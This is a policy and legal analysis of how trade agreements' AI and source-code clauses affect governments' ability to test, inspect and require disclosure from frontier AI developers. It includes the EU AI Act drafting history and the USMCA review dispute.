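Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda and other reporters that countries ready for a particular initiative can go ahead and let the others join later. If this applies to AI, Singapore and one or two neighbours could start sharing safety evaluations without waiting for all eleven members. The same flexibility would let any member stay out.

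### What the surveys count as an AI provision

Several studies have looked at AI across many trade agreements at once. Their results depend heavily on what they count.

The narrowest approach is to look for explicit mentions of AI. ESCAP, the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, did this for agreements up to January 2025, and Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) reports the results. Only 2.5% of trade agreements worldwide explicitly refer to AI. Of 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific, nine have provisions specifically on AI, and the other five mention it as part of wider cooperation.

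This is a sound way to show how rare the subject still is, but a mention can have little legal effect. The later UK–India trade agreement, for example, includes AI in its definition of "emerging technology", along with quantum technologies and the Internet of Things. A definition imposes no duty by itself, and its effect depends on the articles that use the term.

*Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) takes a much broader approach, scoring 16 agreements that involve 50 countries on their rules in five fields: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. In each field, an agreement earns up to five points for structure (a footnote scores one and a whole chapter five), up to five for location, and up to five for the strength of the commitment, for a maximum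 of 15 points per field and 75 overall. The average score is 30 points (40%), and the median is 40 (53%).

All five fields concern data. They matter to AI companies, but none covers how an AI model behaves. The CPTPP, whose 2016 text has no article on AI, scores high because it has firm rules on data flows and servers, while DEPA scores low even though it has an AI article. A high score on this index therefore doesn't mean that an agreement does anything for AI safety.

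The coding of DEPA also has problems. Khorana and Mahate place its rule on open government data in Article 5.1 and label it an obligation. In the treaty, the rule is in Article 9.5 and uses the words "shall endeavour", which should score one point less than an obligation on their own scale. These errors don't overturn their broad findings, but they are a reason to check a single agreement's score against the treaty text before relying on it.

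Their more useful finding is that a small group of countries writes standard clauses and most others adopt them. Agreements among English-speaking and Pacific countries tend to have firm, enforceable rules, while those centred on ASEAN tend to use softer language or wide exceptions. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement, has rules on data that appear strict, but in its footnotes the parties affirm that the government imposing a restriction decides for itself whether it is necessary.

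If a safety duty were added to one of the standard clauses, it could reach many countries this way, but some would probably attach a similar footnote.

### Why more trade is not evidence of safer AI

In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper from the think tank ECIPE, Sisto and van der Marel ask whether AI-related provisions increase trade. They find 537 such provisions in 137 agreements, and 60% of the provisions are binding. Like Khorana and Mahate, they define AI-related provisions broadly. Their 22 types include data protection rules, intellectual property and bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions. They put provisions specifically on AI in the same category as those on data sharing, technical standards and competition policy.

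They then use a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how a trade agreement affects trade between two countries. They follow each pair of countries over time, filter out whatever affected all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, and compare pairs whose agreements contain many of these provisions with pairs whose agreements contain few or none.

For binding provisions, the model's coefficients are 0.150 for the depth of an agreement and −0.026 for having one. Together they imply a trade gain of e^(0.150 − 0.026) − 1, or 13.2%, in industries that use a lot of AI, compared with 11.8% for non-binding provisions. If these estimates are right, non-binding provisions increase trade nearly as much as binding ones, so a best-endeavour provision can still be worth including in an agreement.

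The evidence for this is fairly weak. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, so if the provisions had no effect, chance alone would produce results this strong up to one time in ten. When the researchers added the provisions of earlier or later years to the model as a check, the main estimates were no longer significant. A different version of the model gives estimates of 12.5% to 13.5% for binding provisions but only about 8.5% for non-binding ones.

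The figures are also very weak evidence about articles like DEPA's. The trade data end in 2020, and DEPA took effect in January 2021. When the researchers tested each category of provisions separately, binding provisions in the category that includes AI had no significant effect. They classed an industry as "AI-intensive" if an above-median share of its European firms used at least one AI technology in 2021, a group that includes real estate and wood and paper products.

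The gravity model measures exports, so even a flawless estimate would not show whether AI had become safer. Exports can grow because a treaty lets a company sell an untested AI model in more countries, or fall because a regulator kept a dangerous one off the market.

To find out whether trade agreements make AI safer, researchers would need to measure their effects, such as whether countries passed testing or reporting laws after signing, whether developers changed or delayed releases as a result, and whether serious incidents became rarer. Few AI articles are in force and none are firm, so there is little to study yet.

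### The nearest existing duties

None of the published AI provisions described here requires anyone to evaluate a frontier model, disclose safety information about it or report an incident. They don't require governments to pass laws imposing these duties either. The texts of the EU–Canada agreement and DEFA have not been published, so it is unclear whether they contain such requirements.

The closest existing duties are in articles about other subjects. The EU–Singapore agreement has three of them.

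The firmest provision is on consumer protection. Article 12 says each side must have measures that aim to ensure that suppliers give clear, complete and accurate information about their goods and services. This would cover a chatbot subscription that a Singaporean buys for private use, and a false claim about what the chatbot can do might well break the resulting law. But the article protects only consumers who buy the service. It doesn't protect people harmed by someone else's use of the chatbot, or companies, which are important customers for frontier models. It also calls for measures on the safety of goods, but not of services.

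Article 22, on cybersecurity, partly resembles both incident reporting and a published safety framework. The parties shall endeavour to deal with cybersecurity incidents in good time, share information about them, and encourage companies to manage cybersecurity risks according to best practice and open standards. If an AI agent broke into networks in both Singapore and the EU, the two governments would have to try to help each other. But under the article, the developer would have no duty to tell either government, and no company has to publish how it manages its risks.

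Even so, a government might not share an incident report, because Article 37 lets either government withhold confidential information if disclosure would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. A treaty clause on sharing incident reports would have to address this exception, or a government could withhold the most informative parts of every report.

On pre-release testing, the nearest provision is the best-endeavour promise on mutual recognition in Article 23, which creates no duty to test.

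The agreements contain no comparable duty, even a weak one, to give access to model weights or allow inspection of source code. Many of them instead limit a government's ability to demand source code from a developer.

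## Testing a duty against source-code clauses

A source-code clause stops a government from demanding a foreign company's source code, the human-readable instructions that software is built from, as a condition of entering its market. Software companies want this protection because a government with their code could pass it to a local competitor. The Trans-Pacific version is older than any law on frontier models, but a law that lets safety inspectors look inside a model could still violate it. Whether it does depends on what the clause protects, which demands it bans, when the ban applies, whose software it covers and what exceptions it makes.

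### Taking a clause apart

All the clauses protect source code, but none fully defines it. The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, according to the text in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is probably mass-market software, while a model that a developer adapts for a single bank probably isn't. USMCA dropped the mass-market limit, and its Article 19.16, in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade*, protects source code and any algorithm "expressed in that source code".

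The UK-India agreement also covers algorithms, but only when they are embedded in source code. A footnote in the UK government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade* excludes the same algorithms in any other form, "including in prose". An Indian regulator could therefore ask a British company to explain in writing how its program reaches a decision, as long as it didn't ask for the code. The EU's clauses don't mention algorithms.

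Each clause bans demands for "transfer of, or access to" the code. Transfer means handing over a copy. Access includes letting an inspector read the code on the developer's own computers, so the ban also covers supervised reading rooms. Regulators may still ask for test results or changes to the software. The CPTPP and the EU–Singapore agreement expressly let governments require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, so a regulator could order changes to code it has no right to read.

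It is less clear when the ban applies. Under the CPTPP, USMCA and the EU–Singapore agreement, governments may not demand source code as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of the software. Suppose that Canada fined American developers who refused an annual code inspection but let them go on selling. A developer would argue that the inspection is in practice a condition of sale, because anyone who sells in Canada has to accept it. Canada would answer that the drafters could have banned every demand but chose to ban only those linked to market access. The UK–India clause avoids this argument because it bans the demand whether or not a sale depends on it. The EU's 2026 agreement with Australia, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026), does the same.

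Online services raise another question about the same words. When a customer in Toronto uses a model that runs on a server in Virginia, the software never enters Canada. But the customer uses it from Canada, and a tribunal would probably count that as use "in its territory". A footnote in the EU–Australia agreement settles the point by defining "software" to include software used to supply services.

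The clauses protect only software that a person or company of the partner country owns. Of the agreements compared here, the United States belongs only to USMCA, so it matters most to American developers, and it protects them only in Canada and Mexico. The EU–Singapore agreement would normally be irrelevant if Singapore demanded code from OpenAI, but it would matter if Singapore demanded code from Mistral, a French developer. An American company might gain protection by having a European subsidiary own the software, but giving the subsidiary a licence to use it would not be enough.

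A government can breach a source-code clause without discriminating. If it inspects the code of every developer, including domestic ones, it still breaches the clause whenever it inspects the code of a protected foreign developer.

All the clauses have some exceptions. Some readers worried in 2015 that the Trans-Pacific article would harm free software, whose licences give users access to the code. Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software No Harm No Foul* (2015) sets out legal advice from that debate. The UK–India and EU–Singapore clauses expressly exempt code that its owner shares under an open-source licence. USMCA's digital chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a defence ministry can ask for the code when it buys a model. The exceptions for regulators matter much more for AI safety, and they vary widely.

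| Agreement | What the clause protects | When it bans the demand | When regulators may still see the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | As a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | The article has no exception for investigations |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | As a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | For a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
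| EU–Singapore, Article 11 | Source code | As a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use | Before or after sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate aim; conformity assessment bodies have access too |
| UK–India, Article 12.15 | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not other forms of those algorithms | Always | During or after an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case; designated conformity assessment bodies have access too |
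| EU–India, Article 9.9 (February 2026 text) | Source code | As a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use | Even as a condition of sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate aim; also for critical infrastructure |
| EU–Australia, Article 11.13 | Source code, including that of software used to supply services | Always | "At any time" for an investigation, inspection or examination, including under laws against bias; also for critical infrastructure |
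| EU–Canada | Text not published | Unknown | Unknown |

Summaries of these clauses can mislead. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade* tells businesses that nobody can make software owners transfer or disclose source code, but the article lets regulators, courts and testing bodies require that in the cases shown in the table.

The CPTPP's lack of an exception for investigations is slightly less severe than it looks. A regulator that asks for code after an accident could argue that it is not setting a condition for sale. *Chapitre 14*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, shows that the article is also subject to the exceptions and "non-conforming measures" in other chapters. Non-conforming measures are laws that a country has listed in advance as exempt from certain obligations. A government could rely on its list if it reserved the right to regulate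 the service in question, but governments drew up most of these lists before anyone was thinking about frontier models.

The EU–Canada text will probably not appear for months. Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the EU–Singapore model, since the EU's negotiating directives listed the same subjects. Source code may be an exception, because it was still an open issue in August, according to a Commission document reported by Kroet (2026) in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*. Even a permissive source-code clause would leave Canada bound by USMCA, which would continue to protect American developers.

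DEPA has no source-code clause. The nearest provision in the text from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry is Article 3.4. It covers products that use cryptography, and in it the parties only "affirm their level of commitments". But three of DEPA's members, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, also belong to the CPTPP, and DEPA leaves their existing rights against one another intact. If Chile demanded the source code of a New Zealand company's mass-market software as a condition of sale, the demand would comply with DEPA, but New Zealand could still challenge it under the CPTPP.

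### A "specific" investigation, or an inspection before sale

The difference that matters most for AI safety is between the exceptions in USMCA and those in the EU–Singapore agreement.

Suppose an American chatbot helps a user in Canada attack a hospital's network, although its filters should have blocked the request. USMCA would let a Canadian regulator investigate and order the developer to "preserve and make available" the filter code. The duty to preserve is useful because developers update their software constantly, and the version that failed might otherwise be gone within a week. The regulator would have to protect the code against unauthorised disclosure, and under a footnote, handing it over does not harm its status as a trade secret. USMCA doesn't require the investigation to serve any particular public aim.

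A rule that every developer must open its code to inspection before each release is much harder to fit into this exception. Canada could argue that each inspection is specific because it concerns one named model. But a government can describe almost any demand that way, so this reading would leave the ban practically without effect, a result tribunals avoid when they interpret treaties. "Specific" more naturally refers to a case that a regulator has opened for a particular reason, such as an accident, a complaint or a failed test. A spot check on one randomly chosen developer falls between these cases, and either side could win that argument.

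Under the EU–Singapore agreement, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities may require access to source code "either prior to or following" import, sale or use. A Singaporean regulator could therefore inspect a European developer's code before release.

The EU–Singapore exception also allows a wider range of bodies to inspect code than USMCA does. It covers conformity assessment bodies, including private organisations that exercise powers delegated by the government, so Singapore could authorise a specialist laboratory to examine code. USMCA allows a company's code to be disclosed "to the regulatory body". If Canada wanted a private laboratory to read it, a developer could object that the laboratory is not the regulator.

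The EU–Singapore exception covers access to source code only if the access helps "to secure compliance" with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives. A footnote points to a list of these objectives in the agreement's article on data flows, and the list includes safe and trustworthy AI. Singapore would therefore need a law that sets a substantive requirement, for example that a model's filters must block help with biological weapons. A duty to give access to the code would not be enough by itself, because inspectors would have no other requirement to check.

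Singapore would not have to prove that reading the code was the least restrictive way to check compliance. The data-flow exception includes that test and a ban on arbitrary discrimination, but the source-code clause requires only safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Because its exception is so wide, the EU–Singapore ban mostly prohibits demands that have no regulatory purpose, such as a ministry asking for a company's code to help a domestic rival. Such demands were the original worry behind these clauses, so the EU wording gives software companies much of what they first wanted. However, it protects them far less than USMCA does from regulators who want to inspect their code.

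### Are model weights source code?

None of these clauses mentions model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, tribunals give treaty terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Either side in a dispute over whether the clauses cover weights could use that rule.

A government that wanted a model's weights would first argue that they are not source code in the ordinary sense of the term. Source code is text that programmers write and read. Weights are numbers produced by a training run, often hundreds of billions of them, stored in files that the code loads, and nobody can read them like a program. In this respect they resemble a compiled program, the machine-readable version that customers usually receive, and no clause bans governments from demanding compiled programs.

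Weights don't fit USMCA's definition of an algorithm well either. The definition requires "a defined sequence of steps", and those steps are in the code, which specifies which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. Further training changes the weights but not the steps, much as a route-finding program follows the same steps whichever map it loads. Even if weights were an algorithm, Article 19.16 protects only an algorithm expressed in the source code, not one stored in a separate file.

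The developer's best reply is that the map comparison fits older software, such as a route-finding program, where programmers write the logic into the code. A language model may need only a few thousand lines of code to run, and nearly everything that makes it useful is in the weights. Textbooks describe the general steps, but the particular calculation that turns a question into this model's answer requires both the code and the weights. On this view, the weights complete the sequence of steps.

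Developers could also argue that weights fit a definition of source code already used in software licensing. The GNU General Public License, one of the most widely used free-software licences, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it, and developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which modifies the weights. The purpose of USMCA's source-code clause also supports this reading. Its drafters presumably added algorithms to stop governments from obtaining a program's logic by another route, and it would be odd to protect a few thousand lines of fairly standard code but not the weights, which are the company's most valuable asset.

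The government has the stronger case, mainly because of the words "expressed in that source code". The drafters could have referred to trade secrets if they wanted to protect everything valuable in a program, but they chose a narrower phrase, and a tribunal would need a good reason to go beyond it. Still, a government that relied on access to weights under USMCA would be taking a real risk.

The risk is smaller under the EU–Singapore and UK–India agreements. The EU–Singapore clause doesn't protect algorithms, so a developer would have to show that weights are source code in their own right. The UK–India agreement is even harder for a developer to rely on, because a footnote excludes expressions of an algorithm in "any other form" than source code. A developer that argued its weights express the model's algorithm would be describing such an expression.

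### The five measures under USMCA and the EU–Singapore agreement

To apply the two wordings, suppose Canada imposes the five test measures on an American developer and Singapore imposes them on a European one.

**Pre-release testing passes under both.** The evaluator sends prompts and reads answers, and neither contains the developer's code. A copy trained on those answers would imitate the results without revealing the steps written in the original code, which answers an American developer who might object that the copy would give away its algorithm. Testing a version without the usual safeguards also passes. The result would change only if the evaluator also asked to see how those safeguards were programmed.

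**A published safety framework also passes under both agreements.** USMCA leaves a small risk that the EU–Singapore agreement doesn't, because USMCA's protection of algorithms might cover a description in words. If Canada required a developer to publish the exact steps its filter uses to decide what to block, the developer could argue that Canada was demanding an algorithm from its code in another form. USMCA has no footnote like the one in the UK–India agreement to address this argument. The sample measure requires only risk management procedures and a summary of test results, which fall well short of an algorithm.

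**An incident-reporting duty passes under both agreements.** A developer can report that a fault in its access controls let a model reach the internet without attaching the faulty code. If the regulator then wants to read the code, it can open an investigation, for which both agreements allow access. The report could also provide the grounds for treating the investigation as "specific" under USMCA.

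**Requiring access to weights probably passes under USMCA and is safer under the EU–Singapore agreement.** Under USMCA, the outcome depends on whether the weights are protected material. If a tribunal decided they were, Canada would lose, because it would be demanding them routinely as a condition of sale. Singapore could lose the same argument and still win the case by invoking its right to examine code before release, provided the test served a safety law and the facility kept the material secure.

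Even if weights are unprotected, a testing duty could conflict with a source-code clause because testers need software to run the weights. Much AI software is written in Python, a programming language that developers commonly distribute in readable form. A rule that made the developer hand over readable running code would be a demand for source code. Canada could avoid this by letting the developer either supply a compiled program or install and operate the software without showing the code. Requiring the testing to take place inside the country raises separate questions under the rules on data and servers.

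**Requiring developers to submit source code for inspection would breach USMCA but could comply with the EU–Singapore agreement.** Canada would be demanding code from every developer before it could sell, which Article 19.16 forbids. The article's exception for specific inspections would not cover a standing programme. Singapore could lawfully make the same demand if it had a safety law to enforce and protected the code from leaks.

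The measure most clearly fails under USMCA where it covers the code used to deploy the model. For training code, the wording of Article 19.16 leaves a gap. The article bans demanding a program's code as a condition for selling or using "that software", or products that contain it. Customers buy access to the finished model, while the training software stays with the developer. Canada could therefore argue that it was demanding one program's code as a condition for selling another, which the article doesn't mention. A developer would answer that the drafters can't have meant to protect deployment code but not the more sensitive training code. The gap gives a government already in a dispute an argument to use, but it is a weak basis for a new law. The UK–India and EU–Australia clauses don't have this gap, because they ban the demand regardless of what the company is selling.

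Canada could make the measure comply with USMCA by asking for code only after an incident or a failed test. This would end the routine inspections, but safety would probably suffer little because pre-release testing would continue.

### Does the EU–India clause rule out proactive audits?

India and the EU published the text of their trade agreement in February 2026. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the exceptions to its source-code clause are "reactive by design". On this reading, Indian regulators can see code only once an investigation or court case is under way, and have no standing authority to test high-risk systems before release or audit them regularly afterwards. That would be a serious flaw, because it is better to find a dangerous fault in a medical or lending system before it affects millions of people.

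The text of Article 9.9 in *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), from India's Department of Commerce, doesn't support the central claim. The article preserves the right of regulators and conformity assessment bodies to require source code "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use". They may require it for an inspection, examination, investigation or court case. A condition for import or sale takes effect before the product reaches customers, so an inspection before release fits the wording. Regular audits fit too, because India could make them a condition for continued use.

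The permitted aims are also wide enough, since a footnote lists safe and trustworthy AI among them, as in the EU–Singapore agreement. Two other provisions address Kushe's particular concerns, critical infrastructure and finance. Another footnote lets India require access to the code of software used for critical infrastructure, as far as needed to keep the infrastructure working, and the article preserves the agreement's separate exception for financial regulation.

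Kushe prefers the UK–India clause because one of its footnotes mentions "algorithmic accountability". That footnote applies to demands for code "in furtherance of or following" an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, much the same procedures as the EU–India text lists. It does not mention conditions of sale. The EU–India wording is more explicit about access before release, which reverses Kushe's ranking on that point.

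The claim that the EU–India ban is unusually broad is also doubtful. Kushe points out that it covers products containing software, such as medical devices and smart meters, but the CPTPP and USMCA cover them too. Kushe also warns that companies could claim protection for a program's logic in any form, because the EU–India text lacks the UK–India footnote on algorithms. But that footnote extends the protection to embedded algorithms and then limits the extension. The EU–India text has no such extension, so a company would have to argue that an article mentioning only source code also protects algorithms.

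Other parts of the criticism are stronger. The EU–India text doesn't mention preserving code, while both USMCA and the UK–India agreement let regulators require it. India could still require companies by law to keep old versions, and logs of a system's inputs and outputs are not source code, so the clause doesn't cover them. But express wording would have saved India from having to argue this. Kushe is also right that auditors need such logs as well as code, and that they need a fixed version to examine when a developer constantly retrains its system.

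The complaint that the agreement favours the EU also has some merit, although the clause binds both sides equally. The exception preserves powers that a government already has under its own laws and doesn't create new ones. The EU already has the AI Act to enforce. India can use the exception for AI safety only if it has people who can read the code and a law whose requirements they can check by inspecting it.

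According to its disclaimer, the published text is still subject to legal revision and may change before signature. If the final version dropped "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use" from paragraph 3(a) without adding something like Singapore's "prior to or following", Kushe's reading would become much more plausible.

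## How source-code clauses have shaped AI laws, and the dispute over them

By October 2026 no dispute panel had ruled on any part of USMCA's digital trade chapter, so nobody knows how a panel would apply its source-code clause to an AI law. But such a clause can change a law without a dispute, because trade officials may read the draft and ask for changes before it reaches a parliament. The best-documented case is the EU's AI Act.

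### How trade officials changed the draft AI Act

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, raised the problem while the European Commission was still writing the Act. Irion (2021) concluded that a law requiring audits of source code would violate the EU's trade clause and would be permitted only if it met the conditions of an exception. Irion presented the study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

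Irion later used the EU's freedom of information rules to look for evidence inside the Commission. The request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (Irion, 2022), covered five years of trade department documents on digital trade that also mentioned source code, trade secrets, algorithms or AI. It was partly successful. Bertuzzi (2023) then based a Euractiv news report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, on internal documents that Irion obtained under these rules.

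Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of a trade policy newsletter, quotes the Euractiv report at length. The key document is a note of 9 April 2021 from the trade department to the department drafting the Act. It thanks the drafters for having already amended the rules on technical documentation, and then asks for more:

- Notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk AI systems before sale, should no longer get "full" access to source code. They should get access only to assess whether a high-risk system complies with the Act.
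- Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, should lose "full" access too.
- Both should have to keep the code confidential.

The Commission published its proposal later that month with all of these changes in it.

The trade officials wanted the draft to match Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which had applied for only three months. Like the UK–India clause, Article 207 bans demands for source code whether or not they are a condition of sale. It exempts regulators enforcing laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", if they guard against leaks. It also confirms that the agreement's general exceptions apply to certification procedures.

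The request for confidentiality follows from this text, but the deletion of "full" does not. Article 207 bans access to source code, and reading part of the code is still access, so if the draft Act breached the clause, deleting that word would not fix the breach. The edit makes more sense as preparation for relying on an exception. General exceptions usually cover only measures necessary for their aim, and a limited power is easier to defend as necessary.

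Article 207 protects only British-owned software, but the AI Act has one set of rules for everybody. American and Chinese developers therefore got the narrower wording too, although the EU had made them no such promise.

### From the 2021 proposal to the law in force

The Parliament and the member states negotiated over the Act for almost three more years after April 2021, and the rules on source code changed again.

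| Text | Who gets access, and to what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal draft, before 9 April 2021 | Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, to source code in "full" | Looser than the trade department wanted |
| Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | The same bodies, to source code | A reasoned request, and a need for the code to assess a high-risk system |
| Final Act, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities, to source code | The same, and other tests and audits must have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
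| Final Act, Annex VII | Notified bodies, to the trained model and its parameters | A reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed |
| Final Act, Article 92, with rules of July 2026 | The Commission, to general-purpose models, including source code and weights | A decision giving reasons, and access appropriate to the evaluation |

Suppose a national regulator suspects that a program for screening job applicants is rejecting older people. Under the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), the regulator could have asked for the source code if it could explain why it needed it. Under the final text, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, it must first examine the developer's data and documentation and run its own tests. It can ask for the code only if these are not enough. The developer can dispute whether they were enough, which would at least delay the inspection.

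The same article gives regulators "full access" to documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. The word that the trade department removed for source code remained for training data. This fits the theory that the trade clause influenced the drafting, because the clause protects source code and does not mention data.

More surprisingly, notified bodies no longer get source code under the final version of Annex VII, which Blue Note Logic's compliance guide reproduces. They get the trained model "including its relevant parameters", which for a language model means the weights. This may be a good exchange for an auditor of modern AI, since the parameters determine most of what the system does.

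### What the documents prove

The documents, as Bertuzzi reports them, show that the trade department asked for specific changes because of a trade agreement and that the Commission adopted them. Few claims about the influence of trade rules on legislation have this much evidence. The newsletter, which favors digital trade rules, treats the episode as proof that such rules have an effect.

The documents do not show what the drafters would have written otherwise. EU law already protects trade secrets, and the drafting department might have deleted "full" for that reason or after complaints from companies. The documents also don't establish that Article 207 required the changes; it may only have led cautious officials to prefer them. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, says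 the EU "had to" scale back its ambitions, which goes further than the evidence. Its source for this is Bertuzzi's article, and Irion co-wrote the brief, so it does not independently confirm the story.

The biggest gap is in what happened after the proposal. Making source code a last resort restricts regulators much more than deleting "full" did, and the April 2021 note cannot explain it. A paper from the Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states, describes amendments to clarify how far market surveillance authorities should have access to source code. The paper shows that the member states negotiated the question, but not whether trade commitments or ordinary concern for business secrets decided it.

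A second request for documents came close to answering this. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission for everything about the AI Act that its trade department had sent or received over the previous two years. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission identified 14 documents, released ten fully or with small redactions, and withheld all or part of the other four. It argued that disclosing the withheld material could help the EU's negotiating partners, both at the WTO and in bilateral talks. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission released more of the material in September 2024, but not all of it.

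The Commission's reason for secrecy implies that its trade department still had views on the subject after April 2021, since documents about a domestic law could hardly help a foreign negotiator unless they discussed how that law fitted the EU's trade position. But nothing in the Ombudsman's decision connects the department's views to a particular change in the Act.

### The wider powers over general-purpose models

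Article 92 complicates the idea that source-code clauses steadily weaken AI laws. The 2021 proposal had no such article because it had no separate regime for general-purpose models. The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to a model, "including source code", to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. For a compliance check, the Commission must first have found the information it already requested insufficient, but this condition doesn't apply to systemic-risk investigations.

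The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set out detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators are doing.

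The EU adopted all this while Article 207 was in force. If the Commission investigated a British developer, it could cite the exception for the safety of users online. That exception covers a chatbot that encourages its users to harm themselves, but it may not cover a model that helps one user make a pathogen, because such a model mainly endangers people who have never used it. The EU might then have to rely on the general exceptions. Any complaint would have to come from the UK, which has its own AI security institute and so has little reason to challenge another government's testing powers.

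The clause narrowed some wording in 2021 but did not prevent much stronger powers five years later. This may be because a frontier model is harder to evaluate from documents than a recruitment program. The 2026 regulation also lists source code and model weights as separate items. A domestic regulation cannot settle what a treaty means, but a developer would find it awkward to argue that "source code" ordinarily includes weights when EU legislators keep naming the two separately.

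### The American reversal and the USMCA review

The United States did more than any other country to spread source-code clauses, but in October 2023 it stopped supporting them at the WTO. Jones, Collins and colleagues record that it withdrew support for these clauses, and for rules on data flows, server locations and non-discrimination, because it worried that they would leave it too little room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The e-commerce text that WTO negotiators finished in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

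This was a judgment about the future, since Washington had no federal AI law that a source-code clause could have blocked and did not point to an inspection that a trading partner had stopped. Still, it matters that the clause's main sponsor came to think it might have promised too much. Under President Trump, the United States has gone back to seeking digital trade commitments, including through bilateral deals backed by tariffs.

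New Zealand also changed course, for a different reason. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the state has breached its founding treaty with the Māori, found that the CPTPP's electronic commerce rules posed significant risks to Māori interests and that the exceptions did not protect those interests well enough. New Zealand then left the source-code clause out of its agreement with the UK. Jones, Collins and colleagues describe this as a general halt, but they also quote from the source-code clause in the EU–New Zealand agreement (Article 12.11), so New Zealand's refusal has evidently depended on the partner and the wording.

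Neither reversal changed a treaty already in force. USMCA's Chapter 19 is unchanged and still contains Article 19.16. The way to change that article is through the agreement's joint review. USMCA's 16-year term ends on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries extend it. At the first review, on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend. The agreement stays in force, but the three governments must now meet every year until they agree on an extension or the term ends. Comments for the 2027 review are due by 12 January 2027.

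Annual reviews give both sides of the source-code dispute a regular chance to press their case, though any amendment still needs the consent of Canada, Mexico and the United States. Canada and Mexico want the certainty of a long extension, and the United States could ask in return for changes to Chapter 19, either to remove the source-code clause or to strengthen it.

### The dispute over oversight and forced disclosure

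Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky raised the issue in a letter on 22 July 2026, three weeks after the review. They and the consumer group Public Citizen argue that the clause blocks oversight of AI and that the industry wants to extend the clause to model weights.

The first claim is true of Canada and Mexico, at least for routine inspections, but much less true of the United States. Article 19.16 protects only foreign-owned software, so an American regulator could routinely inspect the code of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without breaching it. Only a Canadian or Mexican developer would have treaty protection. The AI Act suggests how the clause could still affect American law. Legislators usually write one law for all companies, and an official or lobbyist can cite a treaty obligation towards a few of them as a reason to weaken the law for everyone.

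Canadian critics argue that although the clause formally binds both sides, it restrains Canadian regulators far more often than it protects Canadian companies, because most frontier developers are American.

The claim about weights comes from the industry's opponents and needs checking against the companies' own submissions. A request to protect "algorithms" or "proprietary technology" would not be the same as a request to protect weights. If the clause expressly covered weights, that would end the argument over whether they count as source code. Access to weights, one of the five test measures, probably passes under USMCA now, but it would then fail unless the new text also had a wider exception.

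On the other side, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, defend the clause as a protection against forced disclosure and copying. If a foreign government passes a company's code to a rival, the company may have little chance in that country's courts, but a treaty lets the company's own government take up the case.

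Jones, Collins and colleagues answer that there is little compelling evidence that the clauses give companies additional protection, because the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties containing them. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, makes the same point. This is a good argument against putting the clause in an agreement between, say, Canada and the EU, but it is weaker for agreements that other countries may join. China has applied to join the CPTPP and would have to accept its source-code clause to become a member.

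EDRi's other main objection is that once a treaty protects source code, digital laws have to fit around it, even though the legislature never had the chance to weigh secrecy against accountability first. EU law protects code through copyright and trade secrets law, which have their own conditions and public-interest exceptions, while a trade clause protects all source code, confidential or not. The 2021 note shows, on a small scale, digital legislation being fitted around a trade clause.

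EDRi also warns that large platforms could use the EU–Singapore clause to contest requests for code and delay investigations. That seems less likely, at least in court, because a platform would need a government to complain on its behalf. A platform could still lobby officials informally.

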